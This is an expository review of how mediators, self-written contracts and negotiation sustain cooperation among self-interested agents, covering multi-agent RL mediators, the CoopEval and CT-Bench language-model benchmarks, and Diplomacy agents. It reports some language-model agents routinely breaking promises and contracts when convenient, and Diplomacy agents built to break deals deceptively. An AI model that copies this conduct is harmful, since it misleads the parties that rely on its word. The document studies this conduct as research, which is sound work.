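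In *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues treat mediators as more powerful than a party that can only recommend actions, but less powerful than one that can dictate them. One of their examples shows how a recommendation can fail. Suppose ten agents each have to run a job on one of two machines. The first machine always costs an agent slightly more than 1. The second costs each agent using it nothing if at most nine agents do, and 1 if all ten do. The second always costs less, so all ten agents choose it, for a total cost of 10. Recommending the first machine to one of them doesn't help, because that agent would lower its cost by switching back.

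A mediator can pick one of the ten agents at random and send it to the first machine, which cuts the total cost to just over 1. If an agent stays out, the mediator sends all the delegators to the second machine, so that agent's cost is at least 1, compared with an average of about 0.1 if it had delegated. The agents accept the lottery before they know the result, and the one that loses can't withdraw.

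### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a mediator

Suppose a mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. With the usual rewards, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

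If the partner cooperates without delegating, the mediator defects for the agent, and the agent gets 3, as it would by defecting itself. If the partner defects, the agent gets 1 whether it delegates or defects. If the partner delegates, the agent gets 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting alone and is sometimes better.

Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium, since an agent whose partner always defects gets 1 whether or not it delegates. But learners are unlikely to stay there, because if the partner delegates even 5% of the time while exploring, delegating earns 0.05 more on average than defecting. Delegating early also loses an agent nothing compared with defecting, unlike making a signing payment before its partner has learned to cooperate.

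This mediator needs only the number of agents that have delegated. The mediators in Tewolde and colleagues' benchmark also receive only this number, and they play the same action for every delegator. Language-model agents design the mediators and vote on them, both in that benchmark and in the marketplace simulation of *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026).

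Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that in any symmetric game, where all agents have the same options and rewards, some mediated equilibrium achieves maximum welfare. The mediator can assign roles at random, so that each agent expects an equal share of the maximum. It must also prevent an agent that doesn't delegate from getting more than this share. If no plan for the other agents could do that, then by the minimax theorem the agent would have a strategy that earned more than an equal share whatever the others did. Because the game is symmetric, every agent could use that strategy, and together they would earn more than the maximum, which is impossible.

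The proof covers agents that leave one at a time. Tennenholtz reports that a mediator can also achieve maximum welfare while deterring groups of up to k agents from leaving together, if k! divides the number of agents. With three agents, this condition fails for pairs (k = 2), and whether such a mediator exists depends on the game.

### Training a mediator

In larger environments, nobody knows the best plans in advance, so Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a mediator alongside the agents. Each agent learns from its own reward and has one extra action, delegating. The mediator has one network that chooses actions for the delegators and another, called a critic, that estimates the reward each agent will get given who has delegated.

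The simplest mediator, called naive, maximises the total reward of the agents that delegate to it. This is enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is best for a lone delegator and cooperating is best for a pair. In tests with payoffs that punished a lone cooperator more heavily, both agents delegated about 96% of the time. The mediator cooperated 98% of the time for a pair and about 1% of the time for a lone delegator. Without the mediator, the agents almost always defected.

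The naive mediator fails with three agents. In a public goods game, each agent can contribute 1 unit, contributions double, and all three agents share the result equally. After subtracting its contribution, each agent earns 1 if all contribute. If only two contribute, they earn 1/3 each and the third earns 4/3. The naive mediator contributes on behalf of any two agents that delegate, so the third does better by neither delegating nor contributing.

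Ivanov and colleagues address this with two constraints. Let V_i(C) be agent i's expected total future reward when the agents in C delegate.

1. Incentive compatibility: an agent that delegates should expect at least as much as it would get by leaving while the others stayed. On average over groups C that include i, V_i(C) ≥ V_i(C without i).
2. Encouragement: an agent that stays out should expect no more than it would get by joining. On average over groups C that exclude i, V_i(C with i) ≥ V_i(C).

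The constraints use averages because an agent decides whether to delegate before it knows who else will. A mediator can always satisfy them by doing whatever each agent would have done alone, so the difficulty is raising welfare while satisfying them.

To build the constraints into training, the researchers add weighted terms to the mediator's objective, a technique known as the method of Lagrange multipliers. When choosing an action for agent i, the mediator maximises

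(the sum of V_j over delegators j) + λ_i V_i − (the sum of μ_j V_j over agents j that stay out).

The weights λ_i and μ_j are never negative. The critic estimates what an agent would earn with and without delegating. The training algorithm raises the relevant weight when delegating is worth less and lowers it when delegating is worth more. A higher λ_i makes the mediator favour agent i's interests, and a higher μ_j makes it avoid actions that benefit agent j when j does not delegate.

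In the three-agent game, the best mediator under these constraints always contributes when all three agents delegate. When only two delegate, it contributes for them 75% of the time. An agent that stays out then expects 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, the same as it would get by joining. The trained mediator contributed for a pair 77% of the time, which leaves a small incentive to stay out, and the agents delegated 92% of the time.

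The mediator could deter free-riding more strongly by contributing only when all three agents delegate, but agents would then have more trouble learning to delegate. An agent would benefit from delegating only when both others also delegate. If each of them does so 5% of the time early in training, the average gain from delegating is 0.0025. Under the 75% rule, it is about 0.024, because an agent already gains 0.25 when just one other agent delegates.

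The table gives average rewards in the public goods games, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Game | No mediator | Naive mediator | Constrained mediator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 agents, one round | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 agents, one round | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 agents, one round | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 3 agents, ten rounds, delegating one round at a time | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 3 agents, ten rounds, delegating for the whole game | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

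The constraints matter most in one-round games with large groups, where almost no agents cooperate through the naive mediator. They matter little when agents must delegate for all ten rounds or not at all. Ivanov and colleagues chose games in which the best joint behaviour was obvious, to isolate the problem of getting agents to delegate, so the results don't show whether a mediator could learn a complex task such as Cleanup while also learning to attract agents. Ivanov and colleagues also didn't compare mediators with other methods. Zhu and colleagues later used both versions of the mediator as baselines for their method of voluntary commitment, and reported that their method improved individual rewards and welfare.

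### How long delegation lasts

Agents that delegate for longer can accept a loss in one round in return for a gain in another, as with action contracts that last several steps. Ivanov and colleagues tested this in a two-round game where mutual defection gives both agents 0. Mutual cooperation gives one agent −1 and the other 4 in the first round, and gives each of them 2 in the second. When the agents could delegate separately in each round, the agent facing the loss delegated in the first round 1% of the time. When delegation covered both rounds, that agent delegated 99% of the time, since it would gain 1 overall.

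If the rounds came in the opposite order, this agent would want to leave after collecting its 2. A longer delegation would hold it to the agreement by removing its right to leave partway through.

### Who chooses the mediator's aim

Ivanov and colleagues describe the mediator as benevolent, but its designer decides what it maximises, and that choice can affect whether agents delegate. Their Prisoner's Dilemma with Sacrifice keeps the usual rewards but also lets the second agent sacrifice itself, which gives the first agent 5 and the second 0. The naive mediator, which maximises the agents' total reward, learned to choose the sacrifice most of the time when both agents delegated, because 5 is the highest total. The second agent could get 1 by defecting, so it almost never delegated, and both agents ended with 1.

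The constrained mediator chose mutual cooperation 60% of the time and the sacrifice 40% of the time. Both agents almost always delegated, and welfare was about 4.35. The mediator could raise welfare to at most 4.5 without driving the second agent away, by choosing each outcome half the time. The first agent would then get 3.5 and the second would get 1, the same as when both defect. A selfish proposer would also leave its partner with no more than its outside option. However, a reward contract could reach the full 5, because the first agent could pay the second to make the sacrifice.

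A mediator with a different aim would divide the gains differently. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a mediator to choose which agent leads, with fairness as its objective. One fairness measure it considers is the worst-off agent's reward. In the game with the sacrifice, a mediator maximising that measure would always choose mutual cooperation, so each agent would get 2 and welfare would be 4 instead of 4.5.

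The fair mediator also keeps a record of past rewards, so leaders' behaviour can affect its later choices. This can give leaders a reason to act fairly. Without the record, the mediator could only pick leaders whose selfish choices happened to be less unfair. The method adds a separate incentive at the end of the game, when there are no later choices left to influence leaders.

### What staying out is worth

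Agents can refuse to delegate, which limits what a mediator can do to them. But refusing protects them less than it does under a reward contract, where a single refusal returns everyone to the original game. If one agent refuses a mediator, the others may still delegate, and the mediator can direct them to act against the agent that refused.

In the three-player game Matching, two allies that both play the result of the same coin toss limit the outsider to an average payoff of 1/6. Suppose a mediator tosses the coin for any two agents that delegate, and has all three play the same action if the third joins, which gives each of them 1/3. Every agent then prefers to delegate, and the mediator satisfies both of Ivanov and colleagues' constraints. But three players choosing at random without a mediator would also average 1/3 each, so the fact that all the agents delegate doesn't show that any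 of them gains from having a mediator.

Ivanov and colleagues say that their mediator does not punish agents that stay out, because all it does is make the delegators cooperate less often. This is true in the public goods game, where withholding contributions is the only way to hurt an outsider. But the objective subtracts an outsider's reward regardless of how the mediator reduces it. In an environment with a fining beam, a large enough μ_j could lead the mediator to fire at agents that refused to delegate.

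### A mediator that avoids punishment

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis et al., 2021) argues that punishing agents who don't delegate often hurts the delegators too much. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat does them no harm, because defecting is the best action for a lone delegator anyway. But on a restaurant booking platform, if one person refused to delegate, a punishing mediator would send everyone else to that person's restaurant, and the crowding would make the evening worse for everyone.

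With a Pareto mediator, each agent submits an action and states whether it wants to delegate. The mediator calculates the rewards agents would get from the submitted actions, then looks for different actions for the delegators that would raise their total reward without leaving any of them worse off. If fewer than two agents delegate, it changes nothing.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both agents submit defection and delegate, the mediator cooperates for both and raises their rewards from 1 to 2. If one submits cooperation and the other submits defection, the mediator leaves their actions unchanged, because any change would reduce the defector's reward of 3. Each agent therefore does best to submit defection as a fallback and delegate.

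McAleer and colleagues prove that with two agents, delegating is never worse than taking the submitted action without delegating. With more agents, delegating can be worse, because the mediator compares a delegator's reward with what the submitted actions would have earned, not with what the agent could earn by staying out while others delegate. In the three-agent public goods game, suppose every agent submits the action "contribute nothing". If two agents delegate, the mediator contributes for both and raises their rewards from 0 to 1/3. The third agent earns 4/3 by staying out and would earn only 1 by delegating, so this mediator has the same free-riding problem as the naive one.

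The researchers also tested a two-agent version of Cleanup in which agents decided at the start whether to delegate for the whole episode. The agents learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time, and both the average and the lowest reward rose well above those in the unmediated game. They never learned to delegate to the punishing mediator. When an agent tried it, its partner usually had not delegated, so one agent spent the episode punishing the other and both earned little.

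When both agents delegated, the Pareto mediator in this experiment used a policy trained to maximise their total reward, without checking that each agent would gain. The rise in the lowest reward is encouraging, but the experiment didn't test a mediator that enforces the no-loss rule in a complex environment.

### What a mediator must observe

The Pareto mediator requires every submitted action, including those of agents that don't delegate, and what each delegator would earn under the alternatives. McAleer and colleagues tested the effect of errors in this information, using 300 simulated restaurants and preferences predicted from Yelp reviews. With accurate predictions, the mediator did nearly as well as a central planner. When unobserved private tastes mattered more than the predictions, it did much better than the planner, which often sent agents to restaurants they disliked. Agents could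 avoid the mediator's mistakes by not delegating.

Once trained, Ivanov and colleagues' mediator acts only on the delegators' observations and a list of who has delegated. During training, however, its critic uses every agent's observations and rewards, including those of agents that don't delegate. In *Routing Mediators* (2007), Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz distinguish mediators by the information they have, and study how this information affects which outcomes a mediator can make stable against groups of agents leaving together.

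A mediator also needs reliable control over the agents that delegate. If an agent could claim to delegate and then choose its own action, it could defect while the mediator cooperated on its partner's behalf. Ivanov and colleagues prevent this by running the mediator centrally, which requires the agents to trust the operator. They suggest that cryptography might eventually replace that operator.

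Some plans also require the mediator to coordinate its choices across agents. In most of Ivanov and colleagues' experiments, the mediator draws each delegator's action separately, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the group. Such a mediator couldn't run the lottery for the ten jobs properly, because separate draws would sometimes send several agents to the expensive machine and sometimes none.

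## Contracts that language-model agents write themselves

In the MOCA experiments, Christoffersen and colleagues decided which agents would transfer reward and for what, so the proposer chose only the amount. Given a description of a game, language models can propose the terms themselves in words or code, argue over them and decide whether to sign.

When language-model agents write their own contracts, the designer no longer has to understand the game well enough to build a good contract space. But the agents can make mistakes that such a space would rule out, such as rewarding the wrong action or leaving out a step the agreement depends on. They also usually have to work out what a contract is worth by reasoning about it, whereas MOCA's agents had played under many contracts before they bargained.

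Yocum and colleagues made an early attempt in 2023, when they extended Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft, to several agents and added a way to negotiate contracts and judge whether agents had kept them. In one transcript, an agent named Glitch proposed that its partner Gizmo give it 11 emeralds at the end of the game. Gizmo calculated that this would leave it with 37 emeralds and Glitch with 41, and accepted because Glitch would have the extra work of mining diamonds. Gizmo compared the offer with an even split, not with what it would get without a contract, so it wasn't bargaining like the selfish agents in the welfare theorem. Larger studies followed only in 2026.

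### How CoopEval's agents agree on terms

Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to compare contracts with other ways of sustaining cooperation, using the same models and games. Two of the games are the Prisoner's Dilemma and the three-player public goods game described earlier. In a third, the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller therefore has a reason to slightly undercut the other, until both charge 2.

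The fourth is a Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if the first invests and the second shares, but the second can instead keep 20 and leave the first with nothing. A selfish first player therefore doesn't invest, and both get 4.

The six agents were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. They agreed on a contract as follows.

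1. Each agent proposes a contract that assigns a whole number to every action. If the number is positive, a player that takes the action receives that amount from the others. If it is negative, the player pays that amount to them.
2. The agents vote for all the proposals they approve of. The proposal with the most votes wins, and a random draw breaks ties.
3. Each agent decides whether to sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if everyone signs.
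4. The agents play the game once.

These contracts contain no free text, but the agents still have to decide which actions to reward and by how much. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent could propose +1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting. The payments cancel out if both agents make the same choice, and a lone defector pays its partner 2. Cooperating then earns an agent 1 more than defecting, whatever its partner does.

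The agents drafted mediators and chose among them by the same kind of vote. CoopEval also tested repetition and two forms of reputation. Under repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under both forms of reputation, agents changed partners every round. In the first form, an agent saw its new partner's recent games. In the second, it also saw what that partner's earlier partners had done.

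### What worked, and where

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The scores for single games are Tewolde and colleagues' averages converted to this scale. The last column gives the average after simulated selection, which makes models with higher payoffs more common.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average | After selection |
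| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's games only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' games | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
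| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts had the highest average, but nearly all of their lead over mediators came from the public goods game. In the other three games, the two were about equal. Repetition did best in the Trust Game. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available, and Tewolde and colleagues think this is why mediators did worse than contracts overall.

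All these devices can sustain full cooperation in theory, so the differences must come from how well the models used them. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts are easier to understand because they state exactly how the incentives change. With reputation, an agent has to interpret a history and guess what it implies about the next round. Agents cooperated less when they had more history to read, which fits this explanation. Tewolde also warns that the ranking applies to these particular versions of each device. In the reputation games, for instance, agents had no way to agree on what counted as bad behaviour.

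Contracts can also hinder cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues tested a version of the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is already an equilibrium. The average payoff was 3.67 out of 5 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and between 4.71 and 4.96 with the other mechanisms. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B averaged only 3.53 with contracts, perhaps because the extra payments confused weaker models.

### Whether the drafts were any good

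In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract removes the incentive to defect if the reward for cooperating plus the charge for defecting exceeds 1, the amount an agent gains by defecting. In the public goods game, an agent gains only 0.5 by keeping its unit, so the smallest whole-number payment is enough. In the Trust Game, the second player gains 10 by keeping the returns, so the reward and charge must total at least 10.

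The models' success at drafting contracts followed this order of difficulty. In the public goods game, 94% of their contracts made cooperation the best choice whatever the others did, compared with 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Trust Game, Claude's proposals succeeded 83% of the time and those of the other models between 50% and 67%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen3-30B's contracts tended to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium without making cooperation the best choice whatever the other agent did. With payments of this form, that can happen only if the two amounts sum to exactly 1, which leaves agents indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

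A group needs only one good draft, if the agents recognise it as good. If two agents each independently write a sound contract 80% of the time, at least one of them will in 96% of games. In most combinations of game and device, at least one proposal won approval from every agent 70% to 90% of the time, and agents then accepted the winning contract at even higher rates. They rarely ended up in the equilibrium where everyone rejects the contract.

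### Scores above 1

Under contracts, the version of Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138 and the one with reasoning averaged 1.055. Because contracts move reward between players, a model can earn more than the payoff from full cooperation, but only at other models' expense.

The public goods game had the most extreme transfers. Qwen3-30B earned an average of 1.78, compared with 1.5 under full cooperation, and Claude earned an average of 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. But they ran each combination of models only three times per game, and the margin of error on Claude's score was 0.62, so a few contracts with very large payments may account for much of this gap. The averages across models and games are more reliable because they are based on more than 50,000 decisions.

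### What selection does

Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, which sometimes cooperated, and the average score fell. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the average score rose almost to the level of full cooperation. Models that refused to delegate or misjudged a contract earned less, so their share of the population shrank, leaving models that used the mechanism well.

Success in a mixed population didn't guarantee survival. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started with the second-highest payoff and ended with the second-lowest. A model that benefits from its partners' mistakes or generosity earns less as those partners disappear.

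The simulation changed only how common each of the six models was. None of them learned, and no new model could enter. This reasonably represents users switching between existing products, but it can't show whether cooperation would survive a model trained specifically to exploit contracts.

### A board game with three kinds of contract

CoopEval's contracts consist of a few integers. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* introduces CT-Bench, a benchmark in which agents negotiate in conversation and the resulting contracts vary in form.

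Two players start in one corner of a 4 × 4 board and try to reach the opposite corner. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of that square's colour. One player has 14 red chips and the other has 14 blue, and each also has two green chips for the neutral corner. A player that reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left. Otherwise it earns nothing.

The benchmark has 80 boards. On 20 of them, both players can finish alone. On another 20, called mutually dependent, each needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, called asymmetric, one player can finish alone and the other needs help.

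In the main version of the game, players cannot swap chips. They can promise to pay for a certain number of each other's later moves, but either can refuse when the time comes. Before the first move, they may also have up to eight turns to negotiate one of these contracts:

- With coded trading terms, the players agree who will pay for which squares. A separate language model, the judge, turns the agreement into structured data, and both players must confirm it. The game then makes the payments automatically.
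- With natural-language terms, the players negotiate the same kind of deal, but the conversation itself serves as the contract. The judge rereads it at each turn and decides whether it covers the proposed move.
- With coded points terms, the players agree how many points, from 0 to 20, each will give the other on reaching the goal.

On boards where the players depended on each other, both finished 61% of the time without a contract. That rate rose to 79% with coded trading terms and fell to 46% with natural-language terms.

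### Why natural-language terms did worse than no contract

The players agreed to cover roughly 1.3 squares per player under both kinds of trading contract. Each needed two, so they still had to exchange promises for the rest. They proposed 3.0 such exchanges per game and accepted 1.4 under coded terms, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted under natural-language terms. When a model declined an exchange, it cited the contract in its written reasoning 74% of the time under coded terms and 94% under natural-language terms. The researchers conclude that the models relied too heavily on the natural-language agreement and overlooked what it left out.

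A second version of the game, in which players swap chips directly, showed the same pattern. This makes the explanation more credible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the language. Coded terms also gave players a short list to consult and a chance to check it before signing. A gap is easier to spot in a list than in a long conversation full of rejected offers. Giving players a confirmed summary in plain English would separate the two effects.

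Poor judging is a less likely cause. The researchers found three errors among 1,155 moves the judge approved under natural-language contracts. That check wouldn't catch moves the judge wrongly refused, but frequent refusals would probably have reduced how many squares the contracts covered.

The models also differ widely from one another, which the averages don't show. The next table covers all 80 boards. Its second column gives the share of promised payments that players without a contract refused to make, and the other columns give how often both players finished.

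| Model | Promises broken | No contract | Coded trading | Natural language | Coded points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% | 76% | 55% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 82% | 86% | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 95% | 94% | 62% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 71% | 69% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 44% | 80% | 65% | 49% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 26% | 68% | 29% | 28% |

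Coded trading terms greatly helped the three models that finished least often without a contract and made little difference to the others. Natural-language terms helped two of those three but lowered the finishing rate of the models that had done well with promises alone. This fits the researchers' explanation that a contract discourages further promises, which would do the most harm where promises were working.

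Most of these games paired a model with a copy of itself. In a smaller set, the researchers paired GPT-4.1 with other models on mutually dependent boards. Qwen3-30B kept 6 of its 102 promises to GPT-4.1 when it moved first and none of 31 when it moved second. When GPT-4.1 moved first against Qwen3-30B without a contract, it scored 0. Coded trading terms raised its score to 54 and gave Qwen3-30B 47. Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its promises, and GPT-4.1 scored about 70 against it without a contract and about 60 with coded trading terms. A contract that protects an agent from a partner that breaks promises can therefore lower the agent's score when its partner is reliable.

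### Strong and weak bargaining positions

On asymmetric boards, the stronger player can finish alone and also speaks first in the negotiation. With coded trading terms, the weaker player's average reward was 68% higher than without a contract, and the stronger player's didn't change significantly. A selfish proposer in the stronger player's position should instead have been able to keep most of the gains from cooperation.

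In 49% of these contracts, each player paid for the same number of squares. The researchers suggest that the stronger player missed better deals because finding them would have meant working out a new route and the terms that made it possible at the same time. An even exchange of squares is easier to think of, even when one player barely needs it.

Points are simpler to bargain over, and the terms became much more one-sided. On 39% of asymmetric boards, and 74% for the two Qwen models, the contract required only one player to give the other points. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, the stronger player asked for 20 points in return for its help and offered none. The weaker player objected that this was a lot for a single red chip and offered 5. They settled on 18 points for the stronger player and none for the weaker.

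One-sided terms can still leave the weaker player better off. That player would score 0 without help, but taking a shortest route earns about 70 points, so it would keep around 50 after paying the stronger player 18. Without the 20-point limit, the stronger player could have asked for nearly all of the weaker player's points.

The terms also depended on what the agents knew about each other. When each copy of GPT-4.1 could see the other's position, chips and best route, the stronger one secured a net 12.9 points on asymmetric boards, compared with 5.1 when this information was hidden. Stronger players that made take-it-or-leave-it offers secured a net 7.4 points on average, though players may make such offers mainly when they already have an advantage.

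Points contracts barely raised the share of games that both players finished, from 60% without a contract to 62% with one, no matter how generous the terms were. A promised share of the points gives a player a reason to help, but the players still have to arrange their moves through promises they can break. At the squares next to the goal, where one player sometimes controls the other's only way in, the controlling player broke its promises 21% of the time under points contracts and 30% of the time without a contract.

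Five of the six models played each board only once per contract type, so small differences between them may be due to chance. GPT-4.1 played each board five times. Its finishing rate with natural-language terms changed by 10 percentage points between the single run and the five runs, but the ranking of the contract types stayed the same. The instructions also included each agent's best route, so the agents didn't have to find it themselves.

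### Leaving out contingencies

CT-Bench's natural-language contracts covered too few squares of a board that both players could see. Real agreements also have to allow for uncertain events, and language makes this easy with clauses such as "unless the delivery is late". *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tests whether language-model agents include such clauses in contracts that run over time. The agents mostly left them out, and they negotiated contracts worth less to them than those negotiated by a simple rule that makes gradual concessions. The omissions made their contracts needlessly incomplete, and incomplete contracts can reduce welfare even when every agent keeps them.

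The agents could also break these contracts, and did so when it was convenient. Forbidding this in the prompt, or telling agents they would deal with each other again, made breaches less common but often substantially reduced what the agents earned. Clearer instructions therefore don't replace enforcement. Coded terms avoid this weakness because they execute automatically, but they cover only what the code can express.

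### Selfish instructions and older models

Both benchmarks, CoopEval and CT-Bench, instructed the models to pursue their own score. CT-Bench went further, telling each model that it was a selfish agent and should cooperate only if it would strictly benefit. The researchers' reasons are sensible. The games are dilemmas only if the players care about nothing but points, and someone who gives an agent access to their bank account wouldn't want it to spend their money on other people's goals. A platform also can't count on every user to instruct their agent to be kind.

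This makes the instruction a fair way to test whether a contract can work among self-interested agents. In CoopEval, models most often explained their choices by citing their own payoff and what a rational opponent would do, so their cooperation under contracts doesn't seem to have depended on goodwill. But the instruction didn't make the models consistently selfish. With the same CT-Bench prompt, Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of its promises and Qwen3-30B broke 94%, while the Llama models often made trades that gained them nothing. Repeating the games with a neutral instruction would show how much of the defection and hard bargaining came from the prompt.

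CoopEval's games may also have been too familiar to the models. Tewolde and colleagues removed the games' names and labelled the actions A0 and A1, but in a sample response Gemini still identified "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the payoffs. A model trained on many analyses of a game has an advantage in writing a contract for it. Agents had more trouble on CT-Bench's boards, where the right terms depend on the layout.

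The models in the two benchmarks all date from 2025 or earlier, with GPT-4o dating from May 2024, and by October 2026 the main developers had released considerably stronger ones. GPT-4o had the lowest average score under contracts in CoopEval, so newer models will probably draft and judge terms better. They may also be better at working out how badly a partner needs a deal. GPT-4.1 secured much better terms when it could see its partner's position, so stronger models could produce contracts that work more often and divide the gains less evenly.

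## Agreements that can be broken: negotiation and punishment in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players command armies and fleets on an old map of Europe. A player wins by holding a majority of the provinces marked as supply centres. Two units of equal strength block each other, so a player usually needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player, to take a defended province. The players negotiate before each turn and then reveal their moves simultaneously. The rules don't enforce deals, so a player that promised support can attack instead, and its partner finds out only when the moves are revealed.

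In the chip-giving game, the environment fined agents that broke a contract. In Diplomacy, only the other players can make a broken promise costly.

### Deals about the next turn

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, started with agents that had learned to play Diplomacy without communicating, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. Each agent had a policy network that suggested moves and a value network that estimated every player's chance of winning from a given position. The researchers froze both networks and added algorithms for negotiating.

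A deal covers two agents and lasts one turn. It specifies which moves each agent may make, and an agent breaks the deal by making any other move. The researchers tested two protocols.

- Under Mutual Proposal, two agents can agree only to peace. Neither may then attack the other's units, enter or occupy its supply centres, or help anyone else to do so. Peace takes effect if both propose it, and an agent can be at peace with several others at once.
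- Under Propose-Choose, a deal fixes the exact moves of both agents. Each agent can send one proposal to each of the others, then chooses one deal from those it has sent or received. A deal takes effect only if both parties choose it.

A turn can have between 10^21 and 10^64 legal actions, too many to check individually, so an agent evaluates a deal by sampling. To decide whether to propose peace, it draws likely moves for all seven players from the policy network and averages its estimated chance of winning in the resulting positions. It then repeats the calculation with both parties' moves restricted to peaceful ones. If its estimated chance of winning is higher under peace, it proposes peace.

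When a deal fixes exact moves, an agent also has to consider which deals its partner would prefer to other players' offers. The algorithm uses the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies the two parties' gains over having no deal and picks the deal with the highest product. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of winning without a deal and its partner has a 20% chance. Deal A would raise these to 14% and 22%, and Deal B would raise them to 13% and 23%. The products are 4 × 2 = 8 for Deal A and 3 × 3 = 9 for Deal B, so the algorithm picks Deal B.

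The outside option includes deals with other players. If the agent could reach 12% by dealing with someone else, the products would become 2 × 2 = 4 for Deal A and 1 × 3 = 3 for Deal B, and the algorithm would prefer Deal A. The algorithm therefore simulates bargaining between every pair of players before choosing its own proposals.

### Keeping deals, breaking them and punishing

Kramár and colleagues compared agents that negotiate in the same way but behave differently after reaching a deal.

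- Baseline Negotiators keep every deal.
- Simple Deviators make deals and then choose their moves as if they hadn't.
- Conditional Deviators assume that their partner will keep the deal. They compare their best move that breaks it with their best move that keeps it, and take whichever gives them the higher chance of winning.
- Binary Negotiators keep their deals, but if a partner breaks one, they refuse to deal with that partner for the rest of the game.
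- Sanctioning Agents also keep their deals. If a partner breaks one, they spend the rest of the game trying to lower its chance of winning as well as raise their own.
- Learned Deviators keep their deals until a good moment to break one, then behave like Conditional Deviators.

Each game mixed two types of agent in varying numbers. The researchers played 10,000 games for most combinations, and over 40,000 for each setting of the Learned Deviator. They also ran the Baseline Negotiators against the original agents, which can't communicate. In that test alone, the environment guaranteed that all agents kept their deals.

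| Agents in the game | Which won more often |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline Negotiators and silent agents | Negotiators, up to 1.56 times as often with peace deals and 2.49 times with exact moves |
| Simple Deviators and Baseline Negotiators | Deviators, by a significant margin |
| Conditional Deviators and Baseline Negotiators | Deviators, two to three times as often |
| Conditional Deviators and Binary Negotiators | Deviators in some games where Binary Negotiators are few, but by a much smaller margin |
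| Conditional Deviators and Sanctioning Agents | Sanctioning Agents, by a wide margin when they are the majority |
| One Learned Deviator and six Sanctioning Agents | The deviator, by 1.7% with peace deals and 1.0% with exact moves |

Only one player can win, so when negotiators win more often, agents that can't negotiate win less often. The negotiators' advantage grew with the number of agents they could negotiate with. If six negotiators each win 2.49 times as often as one silent agent, and every game has a winner, each negotiator wins about 15.6% of games and the silent agent 6.3%. With seven identical agents, each would win 14.3%. So when nearly all the agents can negotiate, each negotiator wins only slightly more than an equal share of games, while an agent that can't negotiate wins less than half that share.

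Binary Negotiators stop making deals with an agent that breaks one, which deters a deviator only if those future deals are worth more than the gain from breaking one now. Sanctioning Agents are a stronger deterrent because they also attack the deviator. Both behave exactly like Baseline Negotiators until a partner breaks a deal, so they still benefit from negotiating with each other.

### What punishment costs

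After a partner breaks a deal, a Sanctioning Agent chooses the move that maximizes V_i − αV_j, where V_i is its own chance of winning and V_j is the partner's. The researchers set α to 1, so lowering the partner's chance by one percentage point counts as much as raising the agent's own by one.

Suppose the punisher can choose between two moves. One leaves the punisher and the deviator each with a 20% chance of winning, for a score of 0. The other reduces the punisher's chance to 17% and the deviator's to 12%, for a score of 5. A Sanctioning Agent takes the second move and gives up 3 percentage points. The other five players gain 11 percentage points between them without doing anything.

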